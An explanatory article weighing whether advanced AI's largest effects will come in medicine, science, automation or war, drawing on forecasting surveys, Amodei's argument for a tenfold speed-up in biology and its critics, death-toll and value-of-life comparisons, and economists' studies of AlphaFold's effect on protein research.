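# Which Uses of Advanced AI Will Change the World Most: Medicine, Science or War

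## What does it mean for one use of AI to matter more than another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as reading a scan, writing a program or choosing a target. Doctors, scientists, office workers and soldiers all use it already. Most people who study its future expect very large effects, but they disagree about whether the largest will be in medicine and science, in ordinary jobs, or in war.

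In *Dambisa Moyo considers the far-reaching implications of AI* (2026), the economist Dambisa Moyo names disease, war and economic growth as the forces behind humanity's greatest transformations, and expects AI to alter all three. Moyo does not rank them. Ranking them would require both facts about AI and a decision about what to count.

### Advanced AI and its domains

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including research. The term fixes a level of ability and leaves open when AI reaches it. Definitions differ in how much they ask. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could do for human life, has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. (Amodei is chief executive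 of Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems.)

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a specific test for advanced AI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert, polled in spring 2026, expected agreement that such a system exists to be reached in 2050, if it is reached this century. A system could be far ahead of most researchers and still fail the test because of a single occupation, so the date is a poor guide to when AI will change science or war.

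An application domain is a field in which people use AI, such as medicine, mathematics, office work or war. Domains are hard to compare because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to most activities and prompts further inventions in them. AI's spread is well under way but far from complete. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of US businesses with employees were using AI in October 2026, up from 17 per cent eleven months earlier. For comparison, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after electricity generation began at Niagara.

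*AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that the greatest economic effect of such technologies often comes from the secondary inventions they make possible. This makes it harder to decide which use of AI should get the credit. If AI helps chemists find a better battery material, and cheap batteries then change both delivery vans and military drones, the credit could go to science, transport or war.

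### How large a change counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky set the usual standard in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), which defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative impact is therefore change in human life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger.

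Other writers use "transformative" more loosely, for changes as small as a new way of running a bank. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to define the term more clearly. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources. Changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much they alter those parts), which together give three levels of transformative change.

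| Level | What changes for good | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, so strongly that the measures of human progress and well-being shift radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

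Karnofsky's standard matches the bottom row of the table, so his "transformative impact" is a stronger claim than the middle row's label, "transformative."

Nuclear weapons seem oddly placed at the lowest level. They changed one domain, but a large nuclear war would change every other domain within hours. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that surveillance or autonomous weapons could also have much wider effects than the lowest level suggests, if they led to robust authoritarian rule or an unprecedented great-power war. A military technology can therefore have a narrow effect in ordinary years and still carry a small chance of the widest effect.

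Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced top-level change, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, by itself. Clusters of technologies produced it, together with social conditions. AI may be unusual because it is a method that yields a whole cluster. This is a reason to expect a great deal from AI as a whole, but also to have some doubt that any one of its domains will match the Industrial Revolution without the others.

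The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave AI, on average, a 35 per cent chance of ranking as a "technology of the century", like electricity. They gave it a 24 per cent chance of ranking as a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance of reaching the rank above that, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. They therefore thought AI about as likely to rank with agriculture or higher as to rank with electricity.

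### Four measures of impact

The most direct measure of how much a use of AI matters is how many deaths it averts, how many years it adds to people's lives and how much illness it relieves. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that these diseases would kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

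Economists would more naturally look at economic output, the value of the goods and services people produce. Rich economies have grown by about 2 per cent a year for two decades. The same panel's median expert expects growth of 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

Neither number measures how power is distributed among states or between governments and citizens. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of those eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

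The remaining measure is lasting change in humanity's trajectory, meaning a change in how good the world is for as long as there are people. Extinction is the extreme case. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes another case, in which a totalitarian regime uses AI to find and suppress its opponents and so stays in power for an extremely long time. Such changes can't be counted the way deaths can. The panel's closest forecast is for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. Even this is a loose guide to trajectory, since the survivors might rebuild much the same world.

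A use of AI can rank first on one of these measures and last on another. A cheap malaria vaccine could save more lives than any other product of AI without changing the balance of power among states or adding much to world output, since most of the people it saved would be poor. Software that finds a rival's hidden nuclear launch sites, a possibility that Clarke and Whittlestone discuss, might affect the balance of power more than any other use, though it would cure nobody and add almost nothing to output. Software that does the world's bookkeeping could add the most to output but rank low on the other measures.

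A technology can affect health, wealth and military strength to different degrees, as nuclear weapons did. This is easy to miss because the usual historical example is the Industrial Revolution, when all three rose together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's chart shows world output and war-making capacity both curving upwards in that period.

A measure of impact may not match a single domain. Health, for example, depends on more than medicine. Many members of the panel doubted that drugs found with AI would do much in the near term about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, since poverty and weak health systems keep those death rates high. Several thought AI might help more by making people less poor. For happiness, most groups of forecasters expected people around the world to rate their lives at about 5.5 or 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2040, against 5.44 in 2025, whether AI progress was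 slow or fast. Someone who cared only about that score would have little reason to prefer any domain to another.

### The rival answers

There are four main views on which use of AI matters most. Amodei and others put medicine and science first, arguing that progress in biology can improve human life more directly than anything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, put broad automation first, meaning the use of AI to do ordinary work throughout the economy rather than research and development (R&D). A third group puts military power first, because a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to dictate terms to all the others. A fourth group holds that the domains cannot be ranked separately, because the same systems and knowledge serve all of them.

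Amodei chose areas by their potential to improve the quality of human life, while Erdil and Barnett mostly count economic value, so both could be right. But Erdil and Barnett also claim that automating ordinary work will be the main way AI speeds up medicine. On this point they do disagree with Amodei, because better medicine improves the quality of human life, which is what he set out to measure.

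### Time, choice and harm

Two people who agree on a measure may still rank the domains differently because they have different periods in mind. Clarke and Whittlestone take the long run to start roughly 100 years after the decision to build or deploy a technology. A drug that saves a million lives in the 2030s is an enormous near-term success, but nobody knows what effect it will have on the 2130s.

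The terms "near-term" and "long-term" AI muddle this further. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found researchers using the pair for four contrasts: present-day or much more advanced systems, immediate or distant impacts, well-understood or speculative problems, and impacts of any size or only extreme ones. In one of their examples, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by using survey data to argue that it was not close. Bostrom's argument had never depended on its being close. The contrast between systems and impacts matters most for comparing domains, because ordinary AI can have very long-lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention today's data-hungry applications, which are already changing privacy norms.

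There is also a difference between the total impact of a use and the part of it that present choices can alter. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, Clarke and Whittlestone note, someone else probably would have done so soon afterwards. Electric light mattered hugely; Edison's decision to work on it may have mattered much less. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, make the point exact. They take some feature of the world and ask how much value an event adds through it, which they calculate by multiplying three factors:

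- Significance is the average value that the feature contributes per unit of time, over the extra time that the event gives it.
- Persistence is how long the feature lasts in all.
- Contingency is the share of that duration that is due to the event. It equals 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasts.

Electric light scores high on significance and persistence. Edison's contingency is close to zero.

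Amodei uses the same distinction to explain why he talks mostly about AI's dangers when he expects so much good from it. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas what people do now can greatly change the likelihood of the harms. So someone can consistently believe that medicine will matter most and spend their career on military risk. The argument applies only to benefits that markets will deliver. Amodei claims only that many of the benefits look inevitable, and treatments for people too poor to pay for them are a likely exception.

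Finally, a use can matter greatly because it does harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turns from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks and rightly keeps his definition of it word for word, since the same level of ability makes both possible. War may therefore rank first by size of effect, though it ranks last by net benefit. A claim that some domain "matters most" is incomplete until its author has chosen between these two measures.

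### Five kinds of long-term effect

Clarke and Whittlestone's survey is still a useful overview of AI's possible long-run effects. They searched papers on AI and society for anything that could make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, lock in some feature of the world for an extremely long time, or otherwise permanently change the world's trajectory. They grouped what they found into five areas.

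| Area | How AI could help | How AI could harm | Verdict in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Automated research, cures, cleaner energy | Easier access to dangerous pathogens and weapons; regulation falls behind | Very rapid progress possible; good or bad "very unclear" |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation, more credible agreements | Accidental escalation, less secure nuclear forces | More likely bad on the current course |
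| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | Monopoly, surveillance, rule by a small group | Greater concentration a real possibility |
| Epistemics (how societies form beliefs and solve problems) | Early warning of outbreaks, aids to reasoning | Mass persuasion, loss of trust in good sources | More cause for concern than for optimism |
| Values that steer the future | Help with moral reasoning, less wasteful competition | AI with goals that nobody intended takes control | Either is possible |

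The verdicts lean towards harm, which may partly reflect the literature available to Clarke and Whittlestone. They report that few researchers had explored how AI could improve cooperation, and that they struggled to find anything on how it could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They also set aside the idea that simply speeding up development has long-run effects, because they found the arguments for it less certain. That choice counts against medicine and science, where AI mainly promises faster progress, although Clarke and Whittlestone accept that an early breakthrough could have very long-lasting effects if it averted something like a global pandemic.

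The survey sorts by kind of effect rather than by industry, so it has no row for medicine or the armed forces. Medicine appears under science, in the hope of ending disease, and under epistemics, in the tracking of epidemics. Ordinary work appears mainly under power, because people whose labour nobody needs may lose their influence along with their wages. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss engineered pathogens twice, first as a by-product of faster biology and then as a weapon.

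## Why do many expect medicine to gain the most?

Many people put medicine first because they expect AI to greatly speed up medical progress, and because disease kills so many people that even a modest speed-up would save millions of lives. Amodei, who has worked in biology and neuroscience, made the best-known argument for a large speed-up in October 2024.

### From plentiful intelligence to a tenfold speed-up

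An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots gains it nothing, or as economists would put it, the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei asks what the marginal return to intelligence will be once AI has made intelligence plentiful. He lists five things that could then hold progress back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
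- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- People impose limits, through laws, habits and rules about what researchers may do to patients.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Amodei expects the main obstacles in biology to be slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with the rules on human trials becoming an obstacle later. Because of such obstacles, many biologists have concluded that AI will help them only in limited ways, since it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind, and that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants,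 and invents new methods. Over time it could also loosen some of the limits, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing in living organisms, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a disease. Tools matter so much because they relieve the shortages on his list. For example, a better microscope yields data that nobody could collect before, and a gene editor lets a researcher change one part of a complicated system and see what happens.

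Amodei thinks such discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years sooner. Biologists knew of the natural CRISPR system in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money was probably not the main constraint. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue a large number at once.

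If powerful AI made progress ten times faster, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years from its arrival. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the expected benefits for patients, which include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double, though he notes that nobody could confirm this within ten years. He expects similar progress on most mental illness over the same 5 to 10 years.

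He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though that is at least as fast on average. The longer period matters because working in parallel can increase the amount of progress but can't shorten the minimum time a project takes. Suppose a new kind of therapy needs five year-long rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. Developing it would take at least five years, however many researchers worked on it. With enough researchers and laboratories, though, a thousand such therapies could be developed in the same five years.

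Another reason Amodei expects AI to do more good in medicine than in matters of war and peace is that people working to cure heart disease, for example, have no opponent who also uses AI. In a conflict, both sides can use it, and one side's gains may cancel the other's.

### Which steps rest on evidence

The limits Amodei lists are real and familiar to any working biologist. His claim that one discovery a year drives over half of progress is a judgement, which he qualifies with "arguably". He offers no count of discoveries or measure of progress.

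Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress in biology and medicine, and AI makes them ten times as frequent while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress then runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate, so ten years would bring 55 years' worth of progress, not 100. The full tenfold increase depends on Amodei's further claim that everything else in the field mostly follows from the major discoveries. That may well be true, but the work that follows a discovery also takes time.

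The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because more talent would not have removed the whole 25-year delay. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka came across the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987. In 2005, three research groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which was the clue that bacteria use it for defence. They found the matches by searching genetic sequence databases that barely existed in 1987, so biologists spent part of the delay waiting for data. CRISPR may be a case of one discovery having to wait for another, which Amodei thinks is the less common pattern.

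Several critics think he underrates the general shortage of data. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that AI can crack important biological problems. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* replies that AlphaFold learned from an enormous, clean collection of protein structures that took scientists decades to build. Cancer researchers have no comparable collection. They have to kill a cell to measure what is inside it, so they cannot watch the same tumour cells develop resistance to a drug. *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* makes a similar point about language models, which learned from vast numbers of examples of real language. No similar record of human bodies exists, and privacy laws would make one very hard to collect.

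Amodei could accept most of this, because his own list includes missing data. The disagreement is over how quickly new tools could supply the data, which probably varies by disease. Transformer points out that sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each have a single molecular cause, whereas "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases. Ageing is harder still. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the publication that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. A tenfold speed-up therefore seems more plausible for inherited diseases than for Alzheimer's disease or ageing.

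Other readers think the forecast is too low. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objected that Amodei seems to imagine AI staying slightly above the best humans for five to ten years, when it might become far smarter and far more numerous. Another suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep improving itself but thinks factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. The commenters saw no reason to be confident that AI could not get round those factors. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has yet seen a laboratory with unlimited brilliant researchers, and Amodei calls his own tenfold figure a guess.

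### What the heads of AI companies promised in 2026

Amodei's public statements have since become shorter and firmer. In September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported his prediction that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) describes the video with which Anthropic began selling its shares to the public in November. In it, Amodei said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

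The video's dates are almost the same as the essay's. The essay gave 7 to 12 years from 2024, or 2031 to 2036, on what it called an aggressive timeline. But it counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI, and it warned that everything in it could easily be wrong. In the video, the count has already begun. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), so a cure due by 2036 would have to enter trials within about three years unless testing became faster.

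Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has made the broadest claim, that AI may help to cure every disease. He tends to hedge it, saying "one day maybe" in a clip that opens the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. He was bolder on *60 Minutes* in April 2025, when he said the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade. He gave no date in his latest statement, made when Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-design company he founded, announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November. He spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials", and the company had yet to begin a trial in people.

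Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI might work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of computing power. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports a more modest hope from October 2026, that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years, with all the testing still to come. He connected this hope to AI's progress on hard mathematics and expected similar methods to work in biology, materials science and energy.

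By December Altman was giving much larger numbers, saying on a podcast that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). Amodei finds even the low end of that range hard to believe. They may not disagree much about medicine, however, because Altman seems to have been describing discoveries, while Amodei was describing treatments that work. Altman named computing power and institutions as limits, and accepted that a drug candidate discovered within weeks would still face trials, manufacturing and approval. He also admitted that intuition is a poor guide here, according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026), and he wanted limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such limits would presumably delay some of the science.

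All three men run companies that need investors to believe in large benefits. Amodei wrote in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the good they will do. Earlier in 2026, in a social media post quoted by Transformer, he conceded that the most accurate criticism of the industry, including Anthropic, was that it had not yet delivered on its big promises. The arguments behind the forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but the three executives' agreement adds little evidence.

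### Deaths from disease and deaths from war

Even a much smaller speed-up could matter a great deal, because disease kills so many people. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023. The World Health Organization attributes about 4.4 million deaths a year to injuries, including those from accidents, suicide, murder and war. That leaves roughly 55 million deaths from disease.

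The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden counted almost 160,000 deaths in 2024 from organised violence, which covers wars between states, civil wars, fighting between armed groups and deliberate attacks on civilians. On these figures, disease kills about 340 times as many people as organised violence. The count excludes people who starve or fall ill because of a war, so the true ratio is lower. But even if the full toll were ten times the count, disease would still kill about 34 times as many.

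Suppose AI allows treatments that would prevent a fifth of all disease deaths to arrive ten years earlier. A fifth of the 55 million disease deaths each year is 11 million, or 110 million over ten years. Historians commonly estimate that the Second World War killed 70 to 85 million people, including those who died of famine and disease. Even if the treatments arrived only seven years earlier, they would prevent 77 million deaths, about as many as the war caused.

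The comparison favours medicine because it counts deaths rather than years of life. Most people who die of disease are old, so a treatment that saves them often adds only a few years, while the war killed millions of children and young adults. If each averted death gave the patient ten more years, the treatments would add 1.1 billion years of life. If 75 million people died in the war and lost 40 years each, it destroyed 3 billion. To match that, the treatments would have to add about 27 years per patient. A new cancer drug for people in their seventies could not do this, but a treatment that slowed ageing might.

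### How economists value a longer life

Economists try to put a dollar value on such gains by asking how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year only if they are paid an extra $1,000 a year. Ten thousand of them would together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one would die from the added risk. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure adds up what many people accept in return for small risks, and is not the price of any particular person's life.

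Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, used such choices to work out what a year of life is worth at each age, given a person's consumption, leisure and health. In simplified form, the value of a medical advance to one person is

V = Σ ΔS(t) × v(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here ΔS(t) is how much the advance raises the person's chance of being alive t years from now, v(t) is the value of living through that year, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The value to the country is the sum of V over everyone alive and over future generations.

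Murphy and Topel estimated that a permanent 1 per cent fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable, since someone who survives cancer has more to gain from a treatment for heart disease.

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair argue in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (2021) that slowing ageing would be worth more than curing any single disease. They estimate that slowing it enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, more than fifteen times annual US output at the time. These figures measure what people would be willing to give up for longer and healthier lives, not income anyone would receive, and they do not subtract the cost of the treatments.

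These figures are the value of having a treatment at all, but AI may only bring it sooner. If we assume for simplicity that the $50 trillion cancer cure brings the same benefit every year and that people discount the future at 3 per cent, having it ten years early is worth about a quarter of the total, or $13 trillion.

The method has two weaknesses for comparing uses of AI. It extrapolates from small risks, such as those of a dangerous job, to benefits nobody has bought, such as ten extra years of life for a whole population. Its results also depend on income, because rich people can pay more to avoid the same risk. A drug for wealthy retirees can therefore score higher than one that saves many more children in poor countries.

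### Unequal access and very large wars

The example of 110 million averted deaths assumes that everyone who needs the treatments gets them at once. If only half of them did, the total would fall to 55 million, well below the toll of the Second World War. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting treatments to people, because doctors generally use a drug once companies have developed it. But tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, though doctors have been able to cure it for decades. Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent treatments. He notes that average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if the benefits stayed in rich countries.

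The speed-up is also an assumption, and the total depends directly on it. Treatments would avert 11 million deaths if they arrived one year early and none if they arrived no earlier.

War poses a different problem for the comparison because its death toll varies wildly from year to year. Disease kills roughly the same number of people every year, so a recent year is a good guide to the next. But the Second World War probably killed more people than all the wars since combined. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, studied wars over two thousand years and concluded that the average death toll of past wars is well below the average we should expect, because the very largest wars are so rare that the record contains few or none of them.

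A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be such a case. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) studied how smoke from burning cities would affect the world's food supply, and estimated that such a war could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. The 110 million in the example is 2.2 per cent of five billion. If advanced AI raised the chance of such a war by a total of 2.2 percentage points, the expected deaths would therefore equal the number of lives saved by the early treatments. Nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear war that finely, so a person could accept Amodei's whole forecast for biology and still reasonably think that AI's effect on war matters more.

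Some of the people who would gain most from faster medical progress accept that other risks may justify a delay. Transformer quotes Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, who carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would wait a little longer for a cure if that let people approach the new technology more carefully.

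## What has AI changed in the study and design of proteins?

Amodei expects faster medical progress to come mainly from new research tools, and he cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can supply them. Biologists have used AlphaFold's predictions since 2021, long enough for economists to measure some of the effects. Protein research is therefore the best place to check how far an undoubted AI breakthrough has affected medicine.

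### Why a protein's shape was hard to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain is typically several hundred amino acids long and folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as carrying oxygen or copying DNA. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing its activity. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) gives the example of an enzyme that HIV needs in order to replicate. Structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into the pocket where its chemical reaction takes place, and regulators approved one of these molecules, saquinavir, as a drug in 1995.

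The order of a protein's amino acids is cheap to find because it follows from the DNA of the gene, but the protein's shape is expensive to determine. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from how the rays scatter. A single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s scientists have solved about 130,000 distinct structures, but they know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

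Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence would avoid the experiment, but a chain of only 100 amino acids can take about 10^47 shapes. A computer that checked 10^13 of them every second would need 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) points out that even with a set of candidate shapes, researchers had no formula accurate enough to tell the right one from the many wrong ones that looked almost as plausible.

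### How AlphaFold 2 works

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoids the search by using evolution as evidence. It first looks through databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. *Starting at Go* explains that this helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, if the amino acid at position 80 has usually become larger in species where the one at position 12 has become smaller, the two probably sit side by side, with one filling the space that the other left.

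*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network then works with two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other stores information about how each pair of positions in the chain is placed relative to each other. The network revises both tables through 48 successive blocks of calculation, largely by attention, a technique in which each entry draws on other entries, with learned weights that set how much each one counts. The entries for pairs also have to be consistent with one another, since if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. The network therefore works on triangles of positions and uses two sides to correct the third.

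Another part of the network turns the tables into a shape. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts and rotates them into place. Neighbouring pieces can separate during this process, which lets the network correct one stretch of the chain without moving the rest. The whole network then repeats the process several times, using its own output as a new input. It also produces a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

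DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. CASP's main score runs up to 100, and its assessors treat a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90. Its median error in placing the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

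DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) put 365,000 predicted structures in a free public database in July 2021 and expanded it to more than 200 million a year later. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.5 million users of the website to date. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with newer sequence data, and EMBL has since updated the database to match.

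Proteins often work in groups, so in 2026 the partners began adding complexes of two joined chains. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and Venanzi describe about 31 million candidate pairings, from which only confident predictions go into the database. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* shows why pairs matter with the example of a slime mould protein that looks shapeless alone but forms a stable fold when two copies intertwine.

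### What biologists did with the predictions

AlphaFold's predictions became available for nearly every protein at once, but they added little for proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved. Hill and Stein used this as a natural experiment. They compared the growth of research on solved and unsolved proteins from 2017 to 2024, using about 547,000 well-catalogued proteins, of which roughly 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. They left out papers that only reported a structure.

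Before 2021, research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the solved ones, or by 35 to 40 per cent if only 2024 is counted. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it the probable cause. Because the estimate is relative, the rise could reflect biologists moving from solved proteins to unsolved ones rather than doing more research in total.

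The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilization, but her laboratory did not know how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to form the egg protein's binding partner. Further experiments supported the idea.

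Hill and Stein then made the same comparison for early drug research, using a public database of tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no rise for the unsolved proteins. This is the result that matters most for medicine, but the estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests.

Hill and Stein think chemists probably need more than a protein's shape before they will look for a drug. Somebody first has to show what the protein does and that a disease depends on it, which takes years of work in cells and animals. If Hill and Stein are right, the extra basic research will lead to drug projects later. They doubt the other possible explanation, that scientists had already solved the shapes of all the proteins worth targeting, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins and approved drugs target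 only about 15 per cent of them.

### Did AlphaFold widen the search?

Hill and Stein found that experimenters kept solving new protein structures at about the same rate after 2021. Crystallographers can now use a predicted shape as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, where previously they needed the solved structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, for proteins with no similar solved structure, more than half of the structures solved from a starting model relied on an AlphaFold prediction.

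Economists disagree about which proteins AlphaFold has led researchers to study. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, the number of experimental structures of all kinds rose by 41 per cent after the release, and follow-up structures of proteins already solved rose by 64 per cent. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that appeared were more similar to familiar proteins than earlier first structures had been.

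Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, conclude the opposite. They found that the share of structural projects devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above its old trend. Papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no such change in trend.

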